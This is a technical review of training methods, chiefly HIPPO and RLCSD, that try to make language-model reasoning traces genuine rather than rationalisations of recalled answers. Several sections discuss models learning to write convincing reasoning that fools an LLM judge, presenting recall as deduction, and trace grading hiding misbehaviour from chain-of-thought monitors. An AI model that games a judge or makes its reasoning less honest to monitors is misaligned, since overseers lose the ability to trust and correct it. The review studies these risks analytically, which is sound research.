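| Comparison reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 58.3% |
| Thresholded, weight 0.125 | 62.0% |
| Thresholded, weight 0.25 | 61.7% |

They take the lead of more than 3 points as support for their theory. A simpler explanation is that thresholding removes noise. Suppose all eight rollouts are correct, and four have a win rate of 0.75 while the other four have 0.875. With raw win rates, GRPO turns this small difference into advantages of −1 and +1. With the threshold, all eight get the bonus and the advantages are zero. Raw win rates will nearly always differ a little, so without the threshold, the judge's slight preferences would keep causing large updates to the model.

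Halving the weight changed accuracy by only 0.3 points, which would make sense if most of the effect came from the all-correct groups, where the weight cancels out. But the difference is too small to conclude much from, and Lin and colleagues report no repeated runs or margins of error for this test. Their ordinary reinforcement learning baseline reached 61.2% on MedQA without any comparison. The raw version therefore seems to have lowered accuracy, while the thresholded versions were only slightly more accurate than the baseline.

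Results from other tasks conflict on whether thresholding the reward helps. *Discriminative Perception via Anchored Description for Reasoning Segmentation* (2026) trained a model to pick out objects in images and got its best results with a yes-or-no reward, attributing the weaker results of graded rewards to noise and changes of scale. But when *REVEALER* (2025) trained a model to assess whether images match their descriptions, a graded reward gave 79.6% accuracy, compared with 77.5% for a yes-or-no reward.

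A pilot in *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) is closer to HIPPO, because its rewards also came from a model's judgement. It compared four ways of turning that judgement into a reward for GRPO. Thresholding the judge's probability at one half gave the smallest gain in accuracy on mathematics and coding problems, an average of 7.3 points, and taking the logarithm of the probability gave the largest. The pilot ran each version only once, with standard errors of about 2 points, so it doesn't settle the matter either.

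Beam's developers found that separate scores for each response used only about a quarter of the reward range within a group. Rewards taken from the judge's internal preference scores had the opposite fault and were close to the maximum even when responses hardly differed. The developers chose a middle course, with five levels of preference between 0 and 1. The best form of reward probably depends on how much of the judge's confidence is information and how much is noise, which nobody has measured directly for HIPPO.

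### Limits that the developers acknowledge

Lin and colleagues use only correct answers as hints. They suggest that wrong answers as hints could produce a wider range of bad reasoning and help the judge distinguish a small calculation error from a serious hallucination. Every well-formatted wrong rollout currently earns 1, whether it contains one arithmetic slip at the end or an entirely invented argument. Extending the comparison to wrong rollouts could change that, but the trainer would then have to ensure that a convincing wrong answer never earned more than a correct one.

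They also point out that the model writes its ordinary and hinted traces independently. The two may differ in method or length, and the judge has to compare them as a whole. If both continued from the same opening steps, it would be easier to see where the hinted one went wrong. But a model given the answer may start rationalising in its first sentence, and a shared opening written without the hint would exclude that early rationalisation.

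The last limitation Lin and colleagues discuss is that HIPPO needs more compute. It generates twice as many traces as ordinary GRPO with the same group size, and it runs the judge alongside the model throughout training. They suggest replacing the judge with a small classifier, but note that this would probably require labelled examples of good and bad reasoning. The trainer already knows which traces were hinted and could use that as the label. However, a classifier trained on those labels would learn to recognise hinted traces, and a sound explanation of a given answer would be labelled as bad reasoning.

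## Does rewarding convincing reasoning make it genuine?

HIPPO gives a correct rollout a bonus when a judge prefers its reasoning to reasoning written from a known answer. A model might get this bonus by writing more convincing reasoning without changing how it finds its answers. The judge sees only the text, and a model can justify a memorised answer in text that reads like a derivation. Training makes whatever the judge prefers more likely, so a model that starts out rationalising clumsily may just learn to rationalise more convincingly.

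For example, suppose that 100 correct traces consist of 50 derivations, 40 clumsy rationalisations and 10 polished ones. If the judge gives the bonus to 80% of the derivations, 20% of the clumsy rationalisations and 70% of the polished ones, it rewards 55 traces. It looks useful because it rejects most of the rationalisations. If training then turns every clumsy rationalisation into a polished one, 75 traces earn the bonus, although the model derives no more answers than before.

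These numbers are invented, and a real model might learn to derive more answers instead. The outcome depends on how often the judge mistakes polished writing for reasoning, and on which behaviour is easier to learn.

### How well do small judges agree with a stronger one?

Lin and colleagues tested three small models as judges on correct traces and their hinted counterparts, all from validation questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the reference labels. A trace counted as good only if it passed Gemini's checks of accuracy, knowledge, logic and assertion, as well as an additional arithmetic check.

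| Judge | Accuracy on single traces | AUROC from pairs | Precision@1 from pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 52.8% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.9% | 73.2% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.2% | 78.4% | 84.7% |

The first column, accuracy, is how often the judge agrees with Gemini on whether a trace is good when it reads one trace at a time. The other two columns use scores computed from the judge's comparisons of pairs of traces. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random good trace scores higher than a random bad one, so guessing gives 50%. Precision@1 is how often the top-scoring trace for a question is good.

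Lin and colleagues conclude that small models judge pairs much more reliably than single traces. They may be right, but the columns measure different things. Accuracy depends on the judge's cutoff score. A judge might score every good trace 9 out of 10 and every bad one 7, then call anything above 5 good. With equal numbers of good and bad traces, its accuracy would be 50%, but its AUROC would be 100% because it ranks every good trace above every bad one. Precision@1 depends on the share of traces that are good, which Lin and colleagues don't report. If 80% are good, choosing at random gives a precision@1 of 80%.

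We can roughly compare accuracy with AUROC. If a judge only labels traces "good" or "bad", and ties count as half, its AUROC is the average of its success rates on good and bad traces. With equal numbers of each, that average equals its accuracy. Qwen3-4B would then have an AUROC of 78.2% on single traces and 78.4% on pairs, which is no real difference. The other two models would gain 15 and 19 points from pairs. HIPPO's judge has 4 billion parameters, like Qwen3-4B, so the comparison format may matter least for the kind of judge HIPPO uses.

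Lin and colleagues also blame the poor results of their baseline trained with single-trace scores on small judges guessing almost at random. That explanation fails if the baseline used Qwen3-4B as its judge, because Qwen3-4B agreed with Gemini on 78% of traces.

The labels make these figures limited evidence about rationalisation. Gemini's instructions and the small judge's instructions share several criteria, including a warning against "reverse engineering" an answer, so we should expect some agreement. More importantly, Gemini's labels rate the quality of the text and don't measure whether the model had the answer before it started writing. A flawless argument for a recalled answer is labelled good, and a judge that approves of it is scored as correct.

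The test also measures the judge's accuracy at only one point. In the example of 100 traces, the judge's AUROC for telling derivations from rationalisations falls from 75% to 55% after the model has polished its rationalisations. Lin and colleagues could check for such a decline by retesting the judge on traces from the end of HIPPO training, preferably with labels from human experts.

### Do hinted traces make judging easier?

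Lin and colleagues found that the average score gap between good and bad traces was substantially wider when ordinary traces competed with hinted traces than when ordinary traces competed with each other. The researchers interpret the wider gap as a clearer training signal.

Some of the difference may be simple arithmetic. In a large group with equal numbers of good and bad traces, a perfect judge gives the good ones a win rate of 75% and the bad ones 25%, a gap of 50 points, because half of every trace's opponents are as good as it is. If the opponents are instead hinted traces of middling quality, the good traces always win and the bad ones always lose, so the gap grows to 100 points even though the judge is no more accurate. Finding out whether hinted opponents reduce a real judge's mistakes would require comparing the AUROC for the two sets of opponents.

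The other result concerns inconsistent preferences, where a judge prefers trace A to B, B to C, and C to A. Lin and colleagues counted how many groups of three traces each judge ranked inconsistently, and found fewer with hinted traces for every judge they tested.

But the test with hinted traces is easier to pass. In the direct version, the judge compares all three pairs. In the hinted version, it compares one hinted trace with each of two ordinary traces, and the ordinary traces' scores against all the hinted traces determine their order. Those scores already include the judge's two verdicts, so the order tends to agree with them.

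Even a judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would look more consistent this way. In the direct version, 25% of its triplets would be circular, but only about 11% would be with a set of eight hinted traces, or 20% if equal scores also count as violations. Lin and colleagues also found that violations kept falling as the judges got larger. This is better evidence that larger judges are more consistent, because all the judges were tested the same way.

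### Did the reasoning improve after training?

On MedQA training questions, Gemini rated the reasoning worse after ordinary reinforcement learning, but it rated HIPPO's reasoning above that of every baseline.

Gemini is a different and much stronger model than the small judge used in training, and it still preferred HIPPO's traces. This is evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that the model only learns its judge's quirks. However, both judges assess similar qualities in the text, so a model that had learned to display those qualities could score well with both.

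HIPPO's response to the whooping cough question shows how this might look. The diagnosis and the choice of Regan-Lowe medium are both right, but the model explained the choice by saying that the medium is enriched with iron and cysteine and contains bile salts and crystal violet. Regan-Lowe medium is a charcoal agar with horse blood and an antibiotic. Iron and cysteine belong to option A, a different medium, and bile salts and crystal violet are ingredients of MacConkey agar, which laboratories use for gut bacteria.

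The *Pseudomonas* trace contained the same mistake about iron and cysteine. HIPPO's model corrected the diagnosis but still made up reasons for the last step, in confident technical prose that a small judge could easily accept. Under Gemini's rubric, a single false fact makes a trace bad, so this one should fail. One example doesn't show how common such errors are, but Lin and colleagues chose this one to illustrate faithful reasoning.

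The most important gap in Lin and colleagues' evidence is that they don't report their internal probes for the model trained with HIPPO. These probes look for signs that a model settles on an answer before it reasons, so they might have helped show whether HIPPO makes the reasoning genuine. They are reported only for the original model, the fine-tuned model and the model after ordinary reinforcement learning. If HIPPO restores derivation, the answer should be less visible in the shallow layers during reasoning, and the description-length gap on overlapping questions should rise well above 0.93. If HIPPO only improves the writing, the traces would look better but the logit lens would show the same early answer.

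Since the description-length gap is a flawed measure, it would also help to cut HIPPO's traces short, as Yu and colleagues did with other models, and see how much the answer depends on the later steps.

### How much do stronger judges miss?

HIPPO's judge might do better if it were a larger model. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested three much stronger judges on errors planted at known steps. It started with 450 competition mathematics solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. A language model then rewrote one step from the middle of each solution so that it sounded plausible but no longer followed from the earlier steps, for example by subtracting 19x where the original added it.

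In one task, the judge received the solution up to the suspicious step and decided whether that step followed. In another, it received the whole solution and had to locate the error, if there was one. A false alarm is an error the judge reported in the unaltered text.

| Judge | One step: errors caught | One step: false alarms | Whole solution: errors reported | Whole solution: false alarms | Whole solution: exact step found |
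|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% | 55.8% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% | 68.0% |

The judges did well when told which step to check. When given the whole solution, they still reported most of the errors, but they also flagged 40% to 55% of the sound solutions. If half of all solutions contained an error, about 30% of the solutions that o4-mini flagged would be sound. The whole-solution task is more relevant to HIPPO because its judge also reads whole traces, although its judge only has to pick the better of two traces, not locate the mistake.

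The judges missed more errors in prose than in symbols. The flawed steps that o4-mini caught had a much higher density of mathematical symbols than those it missed. It caught about 94% of errors that changed only a number or an operator, but 81% of those that reworded the step more heavily. Mittal and Arike tested only mathematics. Medical reasoning is mostly prose, so a judge may well miss more errors there.

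Judges were also poor at noticing missing steps. Mittal and Arike deleted up to 70% of the steps in the middle of a solution and asked for a completeness score from 0 to 4. At 70% deletion, the judges' average scores were between 2.9 and 3.3, compared with a reference average of 2.2. GPT-4.1, not a human, produced the reference scores after seeing the deleted steps.

General leniency wouldn't matter much for HIPPO, because it would raise the scores of both traces in a pair equally. But the judges also ranked the solutions badly. The correlation between their ranking and the reference ranking was at most 0.33, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A model that recalls an answer and skips the hard part of the derivation might therefore lose little in the comparison.

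Mittal and Arike use "faithfulness" to mean that the steps follow logically and none are missing, so their tests check whether the reasoning is sound, not whether it produced the answer.

### What can be said for HIPPO's judge?

If training makes the model more fluent at defending known answers, its hinted traces should become more persuasive too, and ordinary rationalisations would gain no advantage over them. This protection is incomplete because HIPPO updates the model only on ordinary rollouts, so the model could learn tricks that it uses when it reasons first but not when it answers first.

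Withholding the bonus from wrong answers avoids rewarding persuasive arguments for them, which are probably the most harmful kind. It doesn't help with recalled answers, because they are usually correct and so can still earn the bonus.

A judge that reads only text can still catch fabricated facts like those in the *Pseudomonas* trace. If it reliably penalises false facts and gaps, the model needs most of a real derivation to write a rationalisation that passes. A student who reads the result then gets a correct argument, even if the model recalled the answer first. A strict judge could make reasoning sounder without making it the cause of the answer. With a weak judge, a rationalisation can pass despite false facts and gaps.

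Rewarding convincing reasoning may even make a model less honest, by encouraging it to present recall as deduction. A model that wrote "I remember this question, and the answer is D" would be honest about its memory, but it would probably still lose to a hinted trace with a full argument, because HIPPO's judge is instructed to prefer a comprehensive derivation.

### Should a reward depend on the trace at all?

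That drawback is small if the trace serves only to teach medicine or mathematics, but it matters more to developers who read traces to find out what a model is doing. Grading traces during training can hide misbehaviour without removing it. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for safer reinforcement learning therefore recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. HIPPO, by contrast, uses a judge specifically to grade that reasoning.

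OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning traces in some of the training of its recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of whether this damaged its ability to monitor them. That is only mildly reassuring about HIPPO, because OpenAI's graders saw the traces by accident, whereas HIPPO deliberately rewards the quality of the trace throughout training.

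Traces may lose their value as evidence even if graders never see them. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, measured how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write in their traces. They found that reinforcement learning can increase this control, and they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces. They acknowledge both measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability.

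OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes checking monitorability during training and before deployment. A similar check for HIPPO would take fairly little work. Researchers could give the model misleading hints before and after training and see whether it becomes less likely to mention the hints it follows. Lin and colleagues report no such test.

A trainer could also leave the trace ungraded and have the model write a separate explanation after its answer. The judge would then compare these explanations, which would still discourage false facts and missing steps. But the pressure to convince the judge might also affect the trace, because the same model writes both, so the trainer would need to run the hint test here too.

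## What does contrasting a right hint with a wrong one add?

HIPPO's judge gives one verdict on a whole trace, so every token in it still gets the same push up or down. On-policy self-distillation uses hints to score the tokens separately, without a judge. In *RLCSD*, Pan, Tao and colleagues (2026) found that reading the right solution mostly changes a model's scores for wording, not mathematics. They try to correct this by subtracting the scores the model gives after reading wrong solutions.

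### Scoring each token with a solution in view

Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, go through the basic procedure. The model first acts as a student and writes a rollout from the question alone. A copy of the same model then acts as the teacher, with a reference solution in its prompt. The teacher writes nothing. It reads the student's rollout and calculates, at each position, how probable the student's next token is. The training signal is the difference in log-probability:

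e_t = log p(y_t | x, s, y_<t) − log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is the question, s is the reference solution, y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is everything the student wrote before it. Training makes a token more likely if e_t is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the teacher gives a token twice the student's probability, e_t is about 0.69. HiLL's hint reliance sums the same kind of difference over a response, but HiLL uses it to penalise hints. Some versions of self-distillation compare the teacher's and student's predictions over the whole vocabulary, not just for the token the student wrote.

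In the pens problem, suppose the student writes that £12 is six lots of £2 and then adds three to the six. GRPO gives the whole rollout one negative advantage, so it discourages the correct "six lots" as much as the faulty addition. A teacher given the right solution should assign "six lots" about the same probability as before and "plus" a much lower one, so the penalty applies to the faulty addition.

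The method also needs little compute, because it can work with one short rollout per question. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) used self-distillation to train Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics for 50 steps. This took 0.66 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), compared with 114 for GRPO. Accuracy rose from 34.0% to 38.0% with self-distillation and to 37.1% with GRPO. But on the 4-billion-parameter version, self-distillation lowered accuracy from 62.3% to 60.1%, while GRPO left it about the same.

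### Why the signal falls on style

Because the teacher is given the solution, it assigns lower probability than the student does to words such as "Wait" and "maybe", so training discourages them. But the student won't have the solution at test time, and may need to stop and try something else. Robert and Qader cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which self-distillation lowered the accuracy of models that reason at length by up to 17% of its original value.

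Pan, Tao and colleagues call this fault privilege-induced style drift, because it comes from information that only the teacher has. To measure it, they sorted the tokens in mathematical rollouts into task tokens, such as numerals and operators, and style tokens, such as "Wait", "Therefore" and paragraph breaks. The average absolute value of e_t was 0.263 for style tokens and 0.083 for task tokens.

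This threefold gap doesn't prove that the solution mainly affects style. Many mathematical tokens only copy a number from the line above, so their probability is close to 1 with or without a solution. The style set also includes "if", "or", "no" and "because", which can be essential to an argument.

Li and colleagues provide better evidence, because they also gave teachers the solution to an unrelated problem. Averaged over ten models, the unrelated solution changed a token's log-probability by 0.100, while the right solution changed it by 0.151. Much of the right solution's effect may therefore come from being given any solution at all.

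### Subtracting the wrong solution

RLCSD, short for Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive On-Policy Self-Distillation, has the teacher score each rollout with a right solution and again with a wrong one. The wrong solution is another of the model's rollouts on the same question, one that failed the answer check. Both go into an identical template, which presents them as a reference solution with the correct final answer. The wrong solution is therefore a misleading hint, and the teacher has no warning that it is wrong. The signal becomes

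e_ctr = log p(y_t | x, s_right, y_<t) − log p(y_t | x, s_wrong, y_<t)

The student's own probability cancels out because it appears in both scores. The table uses invented log-probabilities to show how this might work for two tokens in a correct solution of the pens problem. The wrong solution ends in 9.

| Token | No solution | Right solution | Wrong solution | Right minus none | Right minus wrong |
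|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | −1.0 | −3.0 | −2.9 | −2.0 | −0.1 |
| "18" | −0.9 | −0.3 | −2.5 | +0.6 | +2.2 |

When the teacher is given only the right solution, the strongest training signal is against writing "Wait". A teacher given a wrong solution also makes "Wait" less likely, so subtracting its signal nearly removes that effect and leaves a strong signal in favour of 18.

The contrast could also favour a useful "Wait". If the student has just added three to six by mistake, a teacher that has read the right solution may give "Wait" a higher probability than one that has read the wrong solution, where that step looks correct, so the difference would be positive.

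Only the student's probability cancels exactly. Baumann, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers*, point out that style preferences cancel only to the extent that both solutions produce them. In RLCSD's main experiments, the right solutions came from the dataset and the wrong ones from the model in training, so they may well differ in length and tone despite the shared template. Pan, Tao and colleagues report that the gap between style and task tokens becomes much smaller but doesn't disappear.

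Other methods subtract something different. *CEPO* (Heakl, Shaker and colleagues, 2026) uses only the final answer of a failed rollout. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts what the teacher would favour on other problems if given the same feedback, which removes the teacher's general habits without needing a wrong solution.

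### Why one wrong solution is not enough

Wrong solutions to a problem tend to vary more than right ones, so the wrong solution used as a hint may not contain the student's mistake. Suppose a student's rollout contains the faulty "six plus three". If the wrong solution makes the same mistake, the teacher assigns "plus" a high probability given that solution and a low one given the right solution, so e_ctr is correctly negative. If the wrong solution instead multiplies 12 by 3, the teacher assigns "plus" a low probability in both cases, and e_ctr could have either sign.

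RLCSD averages the teacher's probabilities over four wrong solutions. Suppose "plus" is a mistake, and the teacher gives it a probability of 0.05 with the right solution, 0.8 with the one wrong solution that makes the same mistake, and 0.01 with each of the other three. Comparing against one wrong solution chosen at random would reward the mistake three times out of four. The average of the four probabilities is about 0.21, which gives a signal of log(0.05 / 0.21), or about −1.4, and so penalises the mistake. Averaging the logarithms instead would give about +0.5, which would reward it.

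To test this problem, Pan, Tao and colleagues used a language model to pick the wrong solution least similar to each incorrect rollout. The average signal then had the wrong sign for 51% of these rollouts, no better than chance. With averaging, the rate fell below 8%. This comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the wrong solutions behind the 51% were chosen to be as unhelpful as possible. A single wrong solution picked at random would probably do better.

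They also stop a rollout from serving as its own hint. When the teacher's context contains the exact text it is scoring, it gives every token a probability close to 1, which hides the differences the method needs.

### How the signal changes the GRPO advantage

RLCSD keeps the GRPO advantage A and adjusts it for individual tokens:

r_t = 0.5 · tanh(e_ctr / 1.3)

The tanh function limits r_t to between −0.5 and +0.5, so a few extreme tokens cannot dominate. RLCSD ignores adjustments smaller than 0.02, which leaves about 20% to 30% of the tokens. For those, the new advantage is

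A′_t = max(0, A + r_t) if A ≥ 0, and min(0, A + r_t) if A < 0

In a group with four right and four wrong answers, every token in a right rollout starts with an advantage of +1. With the numbers in the table, the advantage of "18" would rise to about 1.47 and that of "Wait" would fall to 0.96. The max and min prevent the hints from reversing the sign of the advantage set by the answer check. In groups of eight, they matter only when seven of the answers are right or seven are wrong, because otherwise A is too far from zero for r_t to change its sign.

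RLCSD also averages the adjusted and unadjusted tokens separately, so that the adjusted minority still influences training. If 20% of the tokens are adjusted, each counts twice as much as an unadjusted one. Part of RLCSD's effect could therefore come from concentrating ordinary GRPO on tokens where the right and wrong solutions disagree, rather than from the adjustment itself.

### Which parts matter?

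Pan, Tao and colleagues removed one part at a time in experiments on Qwen3-4B. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of competition mathematics problems and on Knights and Knaves, puzzles about who is lying and who is telling the truth.

| Version | Mathematics | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Full RLCSD | 78.4% | 68.2% |
| One wrong solution instead of four | 76.8% | 64.4% |
| A rollout can be its own hint | 76.8% | 63.7% |
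| One average over all tokens | 76.4% | 63.4% |
| Token signal replaces the GRPO advantage | 75.7% | 62.4% |
| Right solution only | 74.8% | 61.5% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 77.0% | 63.1% |
| Untrained model | 75.5% | 60.1% |

The contrast with wrong solutions clearly matters, since removing it lowers scores by 3.6 points on mathematics and 6.7 on puzzles. Whether RLCSD is better than GRPO at mathematics is less clear. Every reduced version scored below GRPO on mathematics, and full RLCSD beat GRPO by 1.4, 1.4, 0.5 and 0.1 points on the four models tested. Two of the three mathematics sets are single years of AIME, and Robert and Qader warn that small gains on such short tests are often noise. RLCSD's lead over GRPO was larger on puzzles.

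Adding the contrast to two other self-distillation methods also raised their mathematics averages, by 1.0 and 1.4 points, to 77.2% in both cases. It adds little training time because the teacher doesn't generate any text. An RLCSD training step took about 17% longer than a GRPO step, and unlike HIPPO, RLCSD needs no extra traces.

Baumann and colleagues tested the contrast without GRPO, starting with Qwen3-4B in its non-thinking mode, in which it answers without a separate reasoning section. Moving the model towards a teacher with a right solution shortened its responses and improved accuracy in training but not on test problems. Moving it away from a teacher with a wrong solution made it return to its thinking mode. Accuracy jumped, though not to the level the original model reached in that mode, then collapsed as responses grew until they hit the length limit. Combining the two gave steady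 improvement with stable response lengths.

This seems to conflict with RLCSD's ablation, in which the token signal without the GRPO advantage barely beat the untrained model. The two groups used different training settings, and much of Baumann and colleagues' improvement came from a model in non-thinking mode, which had more room to improve. Their method still requires checking answers to separate right solutions from wrong ones.

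### Would RLCSD favour a recalled answer?

Pan, Tao and colleagues designed RLCSD to give credit to the right tokens and limit style drift. They don't claim that it prevents a model from recalling memorised answers, and there are good reasons to think it doesn't.

The trace that attributed whooping cough to *Pseudomonas* reached the right option, D. With four right and four wrong answers, its tokens would again start with an advantage of +1. If the reference solution names *Bordetella pertussis* and the wrong solutions name *Pseudomonas*, e_ctr should be strongly negative for the false diagnosis. But the adjustment can lower the advantage only to +0.5, so training would still reinforce the false diagnosis, though less than before. The letter D would probably get one of the largest increases, because the right and wrong solutions differ most directly on the answer letter.

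If the memory is strong, the contrast may not affect the answer. Suppose the model gives D a probability of 0.99 with the right solution and 0.95 with a wrong one. The signal is then about 0.04, which is too small to change the token's ordinary GRPO advantage. Once all eight rollouts recall the answer, there are no wrong solutions to contrast with, so RLCSD discards the group. HIPPO has the most influence in these groups.

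The two methods also take opposite approaches to a model that has seen the answer. HIPPO uses its reasoning as an example of what to avoid, while RLCSD uses its preferences to judge which tokens are good. RLCSD's teacher sees a full solution, which should help it recognise a false step. But RLCSD also allows this solution to be one of the model's own correct rollouts, which may rationalise a memorised answer. In that case, the teacher would favour the same made-up steps.

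The agreement between e_ctr and the answer check doesn't show whether RLCSD can distinguish good reasoning from bad. The average signal was positive for 98.9% of correct rollouts, but a teacher whose hint gives 18 as the correct answer will favour a rollout that ends in 18. A few tokens near the answer could account for much of this result. The answer check already shows which rollouts are right, so RLCSD needs to add information about the steps inside them.

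### What does the teacher gain from the solution?

Several audits in 2026 examined whether giving the teacher the solution improves its guidance. Li and colleagues gave teachers a full solution, only the right answer, or the solution to an unrelated problem. The table shows the average change in accuracy for five models on competition mathematics, with two limits on the length of training rollouts.

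| What the teacher sees | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | +0.9 points | −1.0 |
| Unrelated solution | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Right answer only | −3.7 | −5.0 |

With the longer rollouts, the right solution was no better than an unrelated one, and the bare answer was worst in both cases. The bare answer also changed the teacher's predictions least at the start of training, so a small initial signal is not necessarily safe.

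Li and colleagues then replaced the right answers with wrong ones. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 34.0% to 42.2% with one set of wrong answers and to 39.9% with the right ones. OLMo-3-7B-Think's fell from 63.5% to 58.9% with the wrong answers and to 57.4% with the right ones. The differences between right and wrong answers are small and come from single training runs, so they don't show that wrong answers are better. But the results suggest that much of the effect doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, which supports RLCSD's reason for subtracting a wrong hint.

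Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, reached a similar conclusion with a different comparison. For each of 5,319 problems, they wrote six kinds of reference with the same answer, ranging from the bare answer to a complete reasoning trace. They compared teachers that saw these references with a teacher that saw none but worked in thinking mode, while the student wrote its rollouts in non-thinking mode. The two modes give different predictions, so the student can learn from the teacher even without a reference.

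After 100 steps, this teacher had raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy in thinking mode by 1.8 points. The gain was 1.7 points with a wrong answer, 2.4 with the right answer, 2.4 with a complete trace and 3.1 with a polished solution. The polished solution's 1.3-point advantage over this teacher is the best evidence in Qwen that a reference helps, but it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing six kinds. In SmolLM3-3B, a complete trace added 2 points after 50 steps, but by step 100 all the students tested were worse than the untrained model.

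Using only the answer as a hint made Li and colleagues' models worse on average, but not Zhang, Chow and colleagues' Qwen model. This is probably because Li and colleagues kept the teacher and student in the same mode. When Zhang, Chow and colleagues had the student write its training rollouts in thinking mode, like the teacher, their model got worse instead of better.

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) examined how having a solution changes the teacher's responses. On problems that Qwen3-4B had failed 12 times out of 12, a teacher without the solution succeeded in 1% of new attempts, and one with it succeeded in 64%. But across the three model sizes tested, a third of the improved responses closely copied the solution, and fewer than half gave a self-contained derivation. The solution also helped the teacher recover from a student's mistake,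 raising the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 66% to 88.5%.

A teacher that can finish a problem won't necessarily see where a student went wrong. When Qiu and Agarwal showed the teacher part of a student's reasoning that contained a mistake, it noticed the mistake only 13% to 25.5% of the time, even when it had the solution. In most settings, the size of the gap between the teacher's and student's predictions also barely helped to tell right rollouts from wrong ones. A teacher could therefore push a student towards the reference solution without recognising the student's errors.

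Training gave similar results. When the teacher was in thinking mode and the student was in non-thinking mode, students whose teacher saw only the problem scored higher than those whose teacher also saw the solution, by 15.2 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 8.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter one. Qiu and Agarwal call this reasoning arbitrage, because the student gains from the teacher's thinking mode and not from the solution.

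They also found that a solution can help if the trainer filters its influence. A method called Purified OPSD discounts the preferences that come from the solution alone and keeps the teacher closer to the untrained model. When the teacher and student were both in thinking mode, it raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 points, while standard self-distillation lowered it by 1.9 to 3.6 points. A teacher without the solution would have had no effect here, because its predictions would have started out identical to the student's.

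RLCSD also trains and tests its models in thinking mode, so reasoning arbitrage probably doesn't explain its gains. But none of these audits tested RLCSD itself. A useful control would subtract the scores under an unrelated solution instead of a wrong one. If accuracy stayed the same, RLCSD's gains would come mainly from removing style preferences, and the wrong solution would add little. Researchers could also plant an error at a known step, as Mittal and Arike did to test judges, and check whether e_ctr turns negative there or only when the rollout reaches its answer.

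## Can training make the answer depend on the written reasoning?

HIPPO and RLCSD change which traces and tokens a model is likely to produce, but its answer may still not depend on the written reasoning. Other methods try to strengthen that dependence.

Researchers can test this link by changing the trace while keeping the question the same, as Zaman and Srivastava did. If they replace "six threes are 18" with "six plus three is 9" in the pens problem, a model that relies on its written working should answer 9, while a model that gets the answer straight from the question, by memory or by silent calculation, will still answer 18.

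Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, ran tests of this kind on twelve models. In one example, they asked whether the god Poseidon is similar to Vulcan, but supplied reasoning for a question about Poseidon and Neptune, who are both gods of the sea. GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when given altered reasoning like this.

A low score on this test doesn't prove rationalisation, because a model can have a good reason not to change its answer. On school mathematics, GPT-4 treated the steps that researchers had altered as mistakes and went on to write correct ones. Its answer may well have depended on the rest of the written reasoning.

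### Learning to follow reasoning to a wrong answer

An early method, described by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SCOTT*, trains a small student model on reasoning from a larger teacher. The teacher explains why the right answer to a question is right, then writes a second explanation as if a wrong answer were right. The student learns to give whichever answer the explanation supports. For a wrong answer a′ and its explanation r′, the training loss is

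L = −log p(a′ | q, r′)

Here q is the question. The loss covers only the answer, so the student learns to follow the bad explanation but not to write it. One of the questions is whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. During training, the student might have to answer "no" after reading that the work strains the back and "yes" after reading that it is gentle exercise, so it can no longer determine the answer from the question alone.

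SCOTT also used a similar contrast three years before RLCSD. When the teacher explains the right answer, it favours words that are more probable given that answer than given a wrong one. In a human evaluation of 100 explanations, this raised the share that supported the answer from 48% to 63%.

To see whether students used their explanations, Wang and colleagues replaced half of the tokens at random. A student trained on human-written explanations lost only 1.1 percentage points of accuracy on CommonsenseQA, so it had largely ignored them. Students trained on the wrong-answer pairs were about as accurate as the others with intact explanations, but lost more accuracy when tokens were replaced. But random tokens make a text hard to read, so some of the loss may come from confusion.

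FRODO, the method that Paul and colleagues developed, divides the work between two models. One learns to write reasoning and to prefer correct reasoning over irrelevant reasoning or reasoning that leads elsewhere. The other reads the question and the reasoning, then answers. It trains on the same kind of pairs as SCOTT's student, with an added penalty:

max(0, 1 − [h(right answer, right reasoning) − h(right answer, wrong reasoning)])

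The function h is the model's raw score for the right answer after it reads a piece of reasoning. The penalty disappears once that score is at least 1 higher after right reasoning than after wrong reasoning. The paper prints the difference with the opposite sign, which is almost certainly a misprint because it would reward the model for scoring the right answer higher after wrong reasoning.

Paul and colleagues measured dependence as the fall in accuracy when they swapped correct reasoning for reasoning that leads to a different answer. On StrategyQA, yes-or-no questions that each need several facts, accuracy fell 39.9 points for FRODO and 32.2 for a model fine-tuned on correct reasoning alone. On QuaRel, questions about how physical quantities affect each other, the falls were 31.2 points for FRODO and 29.2 for the other model. But FRODO also made the model more accurate, which left more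 accuracy to lose, so the real gain in dependence may be smaller than these differences.

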